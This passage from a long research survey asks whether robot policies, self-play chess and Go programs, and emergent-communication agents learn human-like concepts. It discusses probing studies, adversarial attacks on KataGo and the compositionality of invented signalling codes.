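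A concept can also be easy to detect inside a model but have little influence on what the robot does. Linear probes identified which kind of prompt a model had received, such as normal or negated, with over 99% accuracy. Yet when the researchers told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 attempts. The models relied on the instruction mainly when the scene left the goal unclear. With an empty prompt, π0.5's success rate fell from 91.0% to 31.6% on tasks where the scene gave good clues to the goal, and from 92.6% to 5.8% on tasks where it didn't.

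Grant and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to find features for 79 concepts involving motion, objects and space, by comparing tasks that involved a concept with tasks that didn't. Removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of concept-task pairs, depending on the model, which suggests that several features often carry the same information.

### Comparisons with less language

To find out whether these concepts come from the language model, researchers would have to look for them in similar robots that learned only from sensor data. Grant and colleagues included one such policy, ACT, which controls two robot arms and takes no instructions. But they wrote recorded numbers into ACT on only ten pairs of episodes, which didn't change the movements at all, and they didn't search it for the 79 concepts. ACT is also much smaller than the other models and did different tasks.

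Mai, Zhu and Do (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, studied the effect of predicting the future by comparing three vision-language-action models with four world-action models, which also learn to predict what the scene will look like. One of the four, Cosmos Policy, began as a video model. They trained sparse autoencoders on each model and sorted the resulting features into three types. Memorised features were specific to a few episodes, reactive features described the present, and predictive features carried information about later states or actions.

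| Models | Predictive items for the current view | Predictive items for actions |
|---|---|---|
| Three vision-language-action models | 0.3–1.2% | 0.5–0.9% |
| Four world-action models | 2.7–17.0% | 2.0–59.8% |

Some items matched stages that people would name. In Cosmos Policy, one item was active during grasping and another while the robot lifted and carried an object. The world-action models also generally disturbed the wrong objects less. But the percentages are rough, since an automatic classifier sorted most of the items. The 59.8% also comes from a model with only 92 active items for actions. Mai and colleagues describe the link between predictive items and better behaviour as a correlation. All seven models took instructions in words, so the comparison can't show what a robot would learn without language.

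Two other studies varied the language more directly. *LA4VLA* (2026) first trained policies on instructions and movements without images. These policies' internal states differed more clearly from one instruction to another than those of policies that skipped this stage. This comparison measures the effect of robot instructions rather than of the general text that a language model learns from.

*APT* (2026) does the reverse, training the action expert without instructions before adding them. It treats the probability of an action a, given the view v and the instruction ℓ, as

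p(a | v, ℓ) ∝ p(a | v) · p(ℓ | v, a)

Without an instruction, a robot that sees a cup and a bowl might be equally likely to pick up either. If the instruction "pick up the cup" is nine times as likely to accompany picking up the cup as picking up the bowl, it raises the probability of choosing the cup to 90%. The robot learns these initial probabilities in a training stage without instructions, so researchers could look for concepts such as "graspable" before instructions are introduced. But language could already have influenced the visual features that the action expert receives.

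None of these studies isolates the effect of language pretraining on a robot's concepts. A fairer test would train two policies of the same design on the same demonstrations, using pictures of the finished task instead of instructions to specify the goal. One policy would start from a language model and the other from a network trained on video without captions. Researchers could then measure how many labelled examples a probe needs to find "graspable" in each policy, comparing them at points in training where both succeed equally often.

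## Human strategic concepts in Go and chess programs trained by self-play

Nearly all the robots in these studies took instructions in words, but chess and Go programs can learn without any language. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by self-play, meaning that it played only against itself. It became much stronger than any person without being given human games or text about strategy. People have spent centuries naming what matters in these games, so researchers have a long list of concepts to look for. If networks could get human concepts only from human data, AlphaZero should have few of them.

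### What people supplied

AlphaZero's developers gave it the rules, including what counts as a win, and a search procedure. They also chose how to represent the board. In chess, the network receives a separate 8 by 8 grid for each kind of piece on each side, with a 1 wherever such a piece stands, and other grids for facts such as whether a player can still castle. The network was therefore given the distinction between knights and other pieces, whereas a video predictor has to learn to separate objects from their surroundings. AlphaZero still had to learn anything that depends on how the pieces relate to each other, such as a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once.

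For each position, the network outputs a probability p for every move and a prediction v of who will win. Training repeats four steps:

1. The program searches through possible continuations, using p and v to decide which ones to explore.
2. It usually plays the move that the search visited most, and continues until the game ends.
3. Training adjusts p towards π, each move's share of the search visits, by reducing −Σ π log p. It also adjusts v towards the actual result.
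4. The updated network plays the next games.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and an 800-visit search then visits them 200, 560 and 40 times. The new training targets are each move's share of the visits, or 25%, 70% and 5%. The network is a predictor in the sense that it learns to forecast its own search and the outcome of its own games.

Later programs such as Leela Chess Zero and KataGo, which plays Go, use similar training, but KataGo's developers gave it more help. One of its inputs marks stones that a player can capture in a ladder, a zigzag chase that beginners learn early. According to *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025), the superhuman program ELF OpenGo often mishandled ladders. KataGo's developers also train it to predict which player will end up owning each point on the board. *AI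 Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses these predictions to measure the tension between groups of stones. Because of the developers' help, finding ladders or territory inside KataGo would be weak evidence that it discovered them.

### Looking for chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained probes for a wide range of concepts. Many came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had written formulas for things like king safety, mobility and threats. The researchers wrote another 116, covering patterns such as forks, pins and pawn structure.

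They took positions from human games, calculated the value c of each concept, and trained a linear probe to predict c from the 16,384 numbers at each layer. A penalty pushed the probe to use only a few of these numbers. For concepts with a range of values, they scored the probe's predictions ĉ by

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the average value. A score of 1 is perfect, and always guessing the average scores 0. They repeated this at all 20 layers and at many points during a million training steps.

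For many concepts, probes did poorly on the raw input and on an untrained network, so their success on the trained network reflects something it learned. Accuracy often stayed low until about 32,000 training steps. After that, it rose quickly over the early layers and typically levelled off by about layer 10. Some concepts followed other patterns, which McGrath and colleagues (2021) described in a longer, earlier version of the study.

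| Concept | Result in the trained network |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's overall score for the position | r² above 0.75 after ten layers |
| Whether the opponent threatens immediate checkmate | Accuracy rises throughout the network |
| Stockfish's scores for threats and for imbalances between the two sides' pieces | Accuracy peaks at an early layer, then falls sharply |
| Number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop | Low accuracy even at its best |

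Most of the concepts that probes captured poorly involved pawns. This may partly reflect a limit of the probe, because there are usually more pawns than other pieces and the penalty makes the probe less likely to track them all. Low accuracy for threats is also ambiguous, because Stockfish's formula depends on both which threats are on the board and how much weight each one gets. AlphaZero may detect the same threats but weight them differently.

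The researchers examined the positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all 12 where the estimate was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen, often as part of an exchange. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for such captures because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the moves that follow.

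To see how these concepts related to AlphaZero's own judgments, McGrath and colleagues predicted v from them with a formula of the form

v ≈ tanh(w · c + b)

where c is now a list of concept values, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. When they used only the difference in the number of each kind of piece, the weights settled near the values that chess players conventionally give the pieces. When they used broader concepts, the number and value of the pieces mattered first, while king safety and mobility became important later. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the study's authors, saw a similar order when he compared games between successive versions, before he had seen these results.

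This result is strong evidence against the claim that networks need human data to learn human concepts. The rules of the game explain it better, because to win, any player, human or program, has to take into account which pieces are valuable and whether the king is in danger.

The evidence is strongest on the recovery test. The probes' rules were also simple, but the researchers used at least 50,000 labelled positions for each concept, so they didn't show that a few examples would be enough. They also tested the probes only on positions from human games, although AlphaZero reaches positions that people rarely do. Most of the concepts they found were in the first half of the network. When they split the later layers' representations into parts without using a list of concepts, most of the parts remained unexplained.

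### Different routes through the opening

AlphaZero's first moves became less varied during training, while those in recorded human games became more varied over time. Before training, AlphaZero gave all 20 possible first moves about the same probability, which is 4.32 bits of uncertainty (log₂ 20). After a million training steps, the average was 2.86 bits, equivalent to choosing evenly among about seven moves. In recorded human games from before 1800, the figure was only 0.33 bits, because almost everyone began by moving the king's pawn two squares. By the end of the twentieth century, it had risen to 1.87 bits in top-level play. The comparison is rough, since the human records come mostly from fairly strong players, and AlphaZero's developers added randomness to its games to encourage variety.

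Separate training runs also disagreed. In the Ruy Lopez, a classic opening, Black has two main replies on the third move that many experts now consider equally good. Two of four runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two strongly preferred the alternative. This is consistent with the argument from the structure of the world. All the runs learned that queens are valuable, because a player who ignores this loses, but runs can differ on two about equally good choices without either playing worse.

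### Inside other chess and Go networks

In some chess networks, human concepts become harder to find in deeper layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a grandmaster-level network that probably didn't learn by self-play. Probes detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. Guessing would give about 50%. The researchers describe this as a drift towards alien representations.

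Alternatively, McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero may use concepts such as threats in intermediate calculations and then discard them, or store them in a form that a linear probe can't read. The last layers only have to choose a move, so those concepts may no longer be useful by then.

Studies of Leela show more directly how such a network reaches its decision. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the representation at each layer into move probabilities, skipping the remaining layers. The moves with high probability followed familiar rules of thumb. In one puzzle, these moves were greedy captures in the early layers and checks at layer 9, while the final output was the correct knight sacrifice.

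Intermediate layers also solved many puzzles that the final output got wrong. The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. In 87.3% of them, the solution involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually chose a quiet move instead. Yet its prediction of who would win favoured the position after the correct move in 97.0% of cases. Jenner and colleagues had earlier found that Leela represents future moves, and *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that it can process positions up to seven moves ahead. Sandmann and colleagues confirmed that this look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles.

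They suspected that the late layers favoured safe play too strongly. When they changed the network's internal numbers to weaken its preference for safer concepts, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. McGrath and colleagues had measured only correlations. Here, changing the internal numbers changed Leela's moves, which suggests that something close to the human idea of playing safe affects its choices.

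The evidence for Go is more limited. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) mentions a 2022 study in which Go networks' representations could predict which technical terms human commentators used about a position.

Sparse autoencoders can also help researchers find human concepts in these programs. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes earlier studies that used such tools to recover piece locations and tactical concepts from chess networks. *Playing Dumb* (2026) applies them to Maia-2, which learned from human games, and compares the features they find with 93 labelled chess concepts. Researchers could use the same list on a self-play network with a similar design. Both networks would play by the same rules, so any difference would help show what human games add. Researchers would need to search every layer, because a concept's location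 can vary even within one network. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), the layers that matter most for knight forks are deeper when the network plays at a higher skill level.

### Teaching grandmasters new concepts

Instead of probing for known concepts, Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to extract new ones from AlphaZero in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*. They started with positions where two late versions of the program preferred different moves, since these were likely to involve advanced ideas. For each position, AlphaZero's search produced a best line of play and some worse ones. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction v in the network's representations, and looked for the sparsest nonzero direction that satisfied

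v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ is the representation t moves into the best line and z⁻ₜ is the representation at the same point in a worse line. The best line therefore contains at least as much of the concept at every step. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

This gave many directions, some of which represented known ideas or applied to only one position. The researchers used two filters:

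- **Teachability.** They found other positions that fitted the same direction and used some of them to train an earlier version of AlphaZero, which at first chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time. They then tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
- **Novelty.** They collected the network's representations of positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if combinations of the main directions in AlphaZero's games reproduced it more accurately than the same number from human games. This removed another 27.1%.

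About 175 of every 10,000 candidates would therefore remain. The novelty filter is weaker than it may sound, because a concept can pass if it is merely easier to express using AlphaZero's games than human games, and both sets of directions come from AlphaZero's representations rather than a person's.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. No one named or explained the concepts to them. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

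| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Altogether, they solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% after. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and worse on 2, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12 for this average, but gains and losses in those proportions imply at least 0.3. An improvement is still likely, though less certain than the paper suggests.

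It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped test this possibility.

The examples suggest why such concepts are hard to describe. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop naturally. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that slightly weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for two less valuable pieces, which worked only because of that weakness. In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice. Chess players have words for every part of these plans, but the researchers admit it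 isn't obvious what the two plans have in common.

If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they learned them from examples, even though nobody had a short description of them. A reporter that could answer only in existing words would have trouble expressing these concepts. But world champions can learn from a handful of examples because they already understand so much about chess, and few people have comparable experience with raw sensor data.

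*Unsupervised Methods for Concept Discovery in AlphaZero* connects this method to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The connection is partial because the method finds directions that explain AlphaZero's choices but does not link those directions to questions people want answered.

### Circular groups in Go

Superhuman Go programs also fail at something that amateurs find easy. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying all its liberties, the empty points next to it.

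Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary specifically to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how that copy would respond to any position. Its training took about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's. The adversary learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, which it then surrounded and captured. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

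More search helped KataGo, but not nearly enough. With 4,096 search visits per move, it is already much stronger than the best human players.

| KataGo's search visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from 50 games each. The adversary loses even to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from its games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He could win even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. The unchanged adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, so the weakness isn't unique to KataGo.

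### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with circular groups. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it won again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two other repairs. In one, they alternated between training the attacker and the defender for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can combine information from distant parts of the board in a single step.

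| Repaired program | Search visits per move | Games a new or retrained attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with circular positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same approach, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same approach, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All these attacks used circular groups. The repairs worked well against attacks the programs had trained on, and they sometimes made new attacks harder. After the nine rounds, for example, a new attacker beat the program in 81% of games at 512 visits, but in only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found a different weakness in the December 2023 version. An attacker could trick it into giving away two stones for no benefit.

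### A missing concept or a poor approximation

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs fail to represent circular shapes, a feature that amateurs learn easily. Their best evidence is that a repaired program, which had learned to handle one version of the attack, could still lose to the next. The successful versions differed in details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it, and people find them all about equally easy to defend against. A program with a general concept of a circular group should have done better.

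However, something in KataGo's network does respond to whether the ring is complete. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal numbers for two positions that differed by one stone, which completed the ring in one of them. The numbers were similar up to layer 25, but a few sets of them differed strongly at layer 26. Training on circular positions changed the same sets in a similar way. This comparison can't show that the network responds in the same way to rings of every size and shape.

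The concept that matters for winning is whether a group is safe from capture. KataGo must have a good approximation of this, or it couldn't beat professionals. Its developer suggested that the network learned a local method of judging safety that fails on larger groups. For illustration, suppose the network passes a running total from stone to stone, adding each stone's liberties. This would give the right total for a straight chain, but in a ring the count could go round twice and turn three liberties into six, making the group look much safer than it is. The researchers haven't worked out what KataGo really computes. The vision transformer also failed, so convolutional networks aren't the sole cause, but a transformer could still learn a local method.

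The Go program therefore seems to have learned a poor approximation of "safe from capture", and it may well lack a general concept of a circular group. Self-play would explain both, because large rings presumably seldom decided games between two copies of the same program, so training did little to correct a method that failed on them. V-JEPA 2 may lose track of hidden objects for a similar reason.

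A probe that uses a short rule to detect "safe from capture" might be very accurate on ordinary games but wrong about rings of stones because the network itself misjudges them. To find out whether the error came from the probe or the network, researchers could train a new probe on positions with some kinds of ring and test it on other kinds. If the new probe succeeded, the network would contain the information but not use it properly. If it failed, the information would probably be missing or stored differently for each kind of ring.

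### From board games to the open world

Chess and Go are favourable settings for learning human-like concepts. The network sees the whole board, the rules never change, and the input already represents the board as pieces and squares or stones and points. Self-play programs such as AlphaZero are also trained to win, which is what human players try to do and what Stockfish's formulas for king safety and mobility are meant to help with. A network that predicts video or vibrations has a different task from the people who might query it, so we have less reason to expect their concepts to match.

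AlphaZero therefore shows that human data isn't always necessary for learning human-like concepts, but not how often raw world data would be enough. The result should carry over best for human concepts that help with the predictor's task, as the concept of a solid object probably does in video. The concept of a promise is a harder case, since a camera shows only some of a promise's consequences and a network could predict most footage without the concept.

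The failures in Go are more worrying for open-world prediction because they occurred despite these advantages. Researchers found the circular weakness by playing a huge number of games against a fixed opponent, and each game had a clear winner under the rules. People often can't repeat a real situation or check a prediction about it, so a predictor's concept that is wrong only in rare cases could go unnoticed for much longer.

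## Signalling systems invented by agents without human language

Unlike AlphaZero, the agents in another line of research can succeed only by communicating. They have no human language, so they must invent their own signals. If the structure of the world were enough to produce human-like concepts, we might expect these signals to stand for things that people have words for.

### The referential game

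Most of these experiments use a referential game, based on a signalling game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969:

1. A sender network receives a target, such as a picture.
2. It emits one or more symbols from a fixed list. The symbols have no meaning at the start.
3. A receiver network gets the symbols and several candidates, one of which is the target, and picks one.
4. If it picks the target, both networks get a reward, and training makes similar choices more likely.

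Suppose there are four objects, and each message consists of two symbols, each of which is either a or b. The agents could settle on either of these codes:

| Object | First code | Second code |
|---|---|---|
| Red ball | aa | aa |
| Red cube | ab | bb |
| Blue ball | ba | ab |
| Blue cube | bb | ba |

In the first code, one symbol gives the colour and the other gives the shape. In the second code, one symbol gives the shape and the other groups red balls with blue cubes, as the invented word "fep" did in the ramp experiment, so no single symbol gives the colour. Both codes give every object its own message, so the receiver can always pick the right object and both codes get the same reward.

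If the agents had never seen a blue cube, a receiver could still interpret "bb" in the first code, because it would have learned the symbols for "blue" and "cube". Such a code is called compositional because the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts. In the second code, the receiver could interpret "ba" only by elimination, which wouldn't work if many objects were new.

### Success on pictures and on noise

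In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) had two agents play a signalling game with photographs of 463 kinds of thing, such as cats and apples. Both agents saw the same two photographs, and the sender used one symbol from a list of 10 or 100 to tell the receiver which to choose. After training, the receiver chose correctly at least 99% of the time in every version of the game.

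To find out what the symbols meant, Lazaridou and colleagues grouped kinds of objects by the symbol the sender used most often for each. They then calculated what share of each group belonged to its most common category, using 20 categories such as mammals and weapons. The best result was 46%, 27 percentage points above chance. One type of sender used only two symbols, which roughly separated living from non-living things. The researchers took this as evidence that the symbols captured general properties of objects.

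Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt the game and tested the trained agents on random noise instead of photographs. The agents still succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Lazaridou and colleagues had also tried showing the two agents different photographs of the same kinds of thing, to discourage them from using visual details. Agents trained that way succeeded on noise 87% of the time. Noise contains no objects, so the agents must have been communicating about something other than objects. When the researchers swapped which noise input was the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in over 99% of pairs. The symbols therefore seem to have described how the two inputs differed rather than what either one showed.

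The agents' representations also came to resemble each other more than the image features they were given. Bouchacourt and Baroni calculated how similar each agent's representations were for every pair of photographs. The sender's similarities had a correlation of 0.98 with the receiver's, but only 0.33 with those of the input features. For example, two avocados became dissimilar, while a cabin in a field and a telephone became almost identical. Two networks can therefore have closely matching representations without either grouping things as people do.

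*The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) points out that agents can win such games with a hash, a short label calculated from low-level details of the picture. The noise test doesn't prove that agents shown real photographs used only such details, and their symbols matched human categories better than chance. But the image features came from a network trained on ImageNet's human labels, which could explain that match. According to *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021), agents in these experiments usually process images with fixed, pretrained networks.

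### Codes in worlds with human categories built in

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, made the human categories much easier to find. Their world had 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles, and the agents received these properties directly. One agent had to find out two properties of an object that only the other could see, by asking two one-symbol questions and getting a one-symbol answer to each. The researchers trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest.

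The agents learned to answer perfectly on the training objects in all three versions of the game, but their codes were very different:

- **64 symbols for each agent.** The answering agent mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pair of symbols. The agents got both properties right in only 25.6% of tests with new objects.
- **Three symbols for questions and 12 for answers.** This was enough for one symbol per property and one per value, but the agents didn't use them that way. The second answer had no meaning without the first.
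- **Three symbols for questions, four for answers, and no memory between rounds for the answering agent.** Each question symbol now stood for one property, and each answer symbol for one value of that property. Success on new objects rose to 74.4%.

The compositional code appeared only after the researchers had ruled out the alternatives, much as grid cells appeared only with certain training targets.

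Agents also lack the human habit of giving common words short forms. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) trained a sender to identify 1,000 inputs, the most common of which appeared 1,000 times as often as the rarest. Messages could have up to 30 symbols, and the most common inputs got the longest ones. With an alphabet of 40 symbols, the average length, weighted by how often each input appeared, was 29.4, compared with 3.7 for English words.

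Long messages were easier for the receiver to tell apart, even before any training, and they cost the sender nothing. The researchers then added a cost for length, so that the agents minimised

L + α|m|

where L is the receiver's error, |m| is the length of the message and α sets the cost of each symbol. The average length fell to 7.2 and common inputs got shorter messages than rare ones. People don't need a special rule for this, because speaking takes effort.

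### Topographic similarity

Researchers usually measure how compositional a code is by its topographic similarity. For every pair of objects, they count how many properties differ, and how many symbols they would have to change, add or remove to turn one object's message into the other's. Topographic similarity is the rank correlation between these two counts. According to *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (2019), it is near 1 for a perfectly compositional code and around 0 for one that gives each object an unrelated name.

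The first code for the balls and cubes scores 1. The second scores −0.5, because a red ball and a red cube differ in one property but two symbols, while a red ball and a blue cube differ in both properties but only one symbol.

But these scores depend on which properties the researchers choose. If we described the same objects by shape and by whether they are "fep", the second code would score 1 and the first would score −0.5. A low score may therefore mean that a code has no structure, or that it has a clear structure based on properties people don't use.

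The measure has other problems even when the properties are right. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, compared it with positional disentanglement, which measures whether each position in a message is about only one property:

(1/n) Σ [I(sⱼ; a₁) − I(sⱼ; a₂)] / H(sⱼ)

Here n is the number of positions, H(sⱼ) is the uncertainty about the symbol in position j, and I(sⱼ; a₁) and I(sⱼ; a₂) are how much information that symbol gives about the two properties it tells us most about. The first code for the balls and cubes scores 1. The second code scores 0.5 because its second symbol, by itself, gives no information about colour or shape. The researchers also wrote a code that scored 1 on this measure but only 0.82 on topographic similarity, because it used two symbols for one property.

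They then trained agents on a harder game, in which the receiver had to reconstruct the target's properties without seeing any candidates. (*Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) describes this as a referential game in which every possible object is a candidate.) Agents trained on enough different combinations of properties could usually communicate about new ones. Surprisingly, their success was almost unrelated to whether their codes were compositional. Accuracy on new combinations was significantly correlated with at least one of three measures of compositionality in only 4 of 141 settings, about as many as we would expect by chance. In one setting, codes with over 98% accuracy had topographic similarities from 0.11 to 0.64.

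In one successful code, two of the three positions each mostly described one property, and the third resolved ambiguities in both. In another, every position carried some information about both properties, and changing any position disrupted the receiver's answers about both. This second code still worked for over 99% of new combinations.

Codes with strong positional disentanglement usually worked well on new combinations. Of those that scored above 0.5 on this measure, 90% were over 80% accurate, compared with 11% of the codes that scored above 0.5 on topographic similarity. Results from other studies are mixed. *On the Correspondence between Compositionality and Imitation in Emergent Neural Communication* (2023) cites a correlation of 0.83 between topographic similarity and accuracy on new inputs, but *Emergent Communication* (2022) found no such relationship when agents communicated about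 images.

### New learners

Compositional codes didn't help the original agents much, but they did help new ones. In the 2020 study, Chaabouni and colleagues froze the senders and trained new receivers to understand them. The correlation between positional disentanglement and learning speed was 0.87 for a receiver of the original design but only 0.35 for one of a different design, so how easy a code is to learn depends partly on the learner. It also depends on the task. *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020) describes tasks on which agents learn non-compositional codes just as fast or faster.

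Researchers can also replace the learners repeatedly during training. Each new learner sees only part of the language, must work out the rest, and then teaches the next learner, as *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space* (2026) explains. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes a theorem that if the learners in such a chain are ideal Bayesian reasoners, the language comes to reflect what they expected before they saw any data. Suppose there are only two possible codes, and learners initially consider the first four times as likely as the second. After many generations, the first code will be in use about 80% of the time, whichever one the chain started with. New learners should therefore make a code more human-like only if their expectations resemble ours.

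Kaszyński (2026), in *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, trained agents to communicate about simulated videos of a ball that slid down a ramp and bounced. The senders received the videos as representations from the vision network DINOv2, and the receiver used their messages to judge which of two balls was bouncier and which had more friction. When Kaszyński trained each sender with three receivers and regularly replaced them, 54% of runs produced a code with largely separate symbols for the two properties, compared with 20% without replacement. When four senders each saw a different part of the video, the share was 100%.

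In another test, two identical-looking balls collided, and the receiver had to compare collisions by how bouncy the balls were and how much heavier one was than the other. The agents were right about both 87.4% of the time with representations from V-JEPA 2, and 77.7% with DINOv2. This is good evidence that a video model trained without labels holds information about mass that fits into a short code. But the receiver was trained to compare exactly these properties, so the agents didn't discover that mass was worth naming. In a game about object categories, where they had no such guidance, the agents did little better than chance on new categories.

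### Taking turns and harder tasks

People both speak and listen, but many experiments give each agent only one role. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) trained groups of ten agents that did both and also learned to imitate each other. In a game with photographs of celebrities, two agents used the same symbol for the same scene 83% of the time. When half the agents only spoke and half only listened, the figure was 14%, but they still won 89% of games because the listeners had learned each speaker's own code.

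In a separate test with colours, newcomers learned the most widely shared codes in about half as many games as the least widely shared ones. But a shared symbol didn't have to match a human concept. In the codes for celebrity photographs, one symbol went with faces that were smiling, young and blond, and another with faces that were male, older and grey-haired. The properties in each group often occur together in the photographs, so one symbol for the group can be enough to pick out a face.

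Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, tested which tasks produce codes that are easy to translate. Agents described photographs of everyday scenes in six-symbol messages, and the receiver chose among ten candidates. The researchers translated the messages into English with a system that had never seen a message paired with its meaning, then measured how closely the translations matched human captions. Their main measure, BLEU, scores shared word sequences on a scale of 0 to 100.

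| The other nine candidates | Receiver's accuracy | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Each from a different category | 78.4% | 9.21 |
| From the target's own category | 70.5% | 7.41 |
| Chosen at random | 80.2% | 6.85 |
| From the same broad group, such as animals | 77.4% | 6.08 |
| Untrained agents, for comparison | 13.6% | 0.07 |

Harder tasks didn't consistently make the agents' messages easier to translate. The hardest, which might require telling one giraffe from another, came second, and Levy and colleagues suspect its agents relied on simple cues such as angle and background. Codes with high positional disentanglement were, if anything, harder to translate. All the scores are low, but the same method scored only 5.65 on Chinese captions. The translator also sometimes added objects that weren't in the picture, so some of the apparent meaning came from its training on English captions.

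Agents' limits can also affect the codes they invent. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) summarises earlier work by Resnick and colleagues, who found that agents with too few symbols can't form compositional codes, while agents with too much capacity memorise a message for each input. Some newer studies, such as *GlossoGen* (2026) and *From Signals to Structure* (2026), use language models as the agents. These models were already trained on human language, so their codes are weak evidence about what agents would invent without it.

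### The role of shared human constraints

People share several of the pressures that made codes more human-like. We have limited memories, speaking takes effort, we take turns speaking and listening, and children have to learn a language from a small sample. This suggests that human vocabulary depends on the limits of its speakers as well as on the structure of the world. The studies by Kottur's and Chaabouni's teams are the clearest evidence, because their agents received objects already divided into separate properties and still often mixed those properties in their messages.

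This is only a partial objection to the argument from the structure of the world. Messages differ from internal representations, so an agent might represent colour simply even if its code has no symbol for it. The games also require much less than prediction does, because an agent can win by comparing low-level details of two pictures, without representing anything that would help it forecast what an object will do next.

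The results for new learners are more relevant to interpreting predictors. A predictor's layers learn together, like a sender and its original receiver, so ordinary training doesn't directly favour a code that a newcomer could learn quickly. A reporter attached to a finished predictor is such a newcomer, and it could have to learn a code as awkward as the scrambled one for the diamond.

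## What scientific predictors learn about physical laws and states

Scientists have already named and defined the quantities they use to describe many systems, such as force, energy and temperature. If a network learns to forecast planets or storms very accurately, we can therefore check whether it has found the same quantities. There are three main possibilities:

- It represents the human quantity itself, such as the angle of a pendulum.
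- It represents a simple re-expression of that quantity, so a short rule converts one into the other.
- It relies on a collection of shortcuts, each of which works in some cases, with no single quantity behind them.

A quantity that humans use and a simple re-expression of it both count as human-like concepts, but even a simple re-expression can look strange.

### Two descriptions of one pendulum

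A pendulum's state consists of its angle θ and its angular velocity ω. For small swings, and in suitable units of time, the state changes according to

θ′ = ω and ω′ = −θ

where ′ means the rate of change. Now define u = θ + ω and v = θ − ω. Then

u′ = −v and v′ = u

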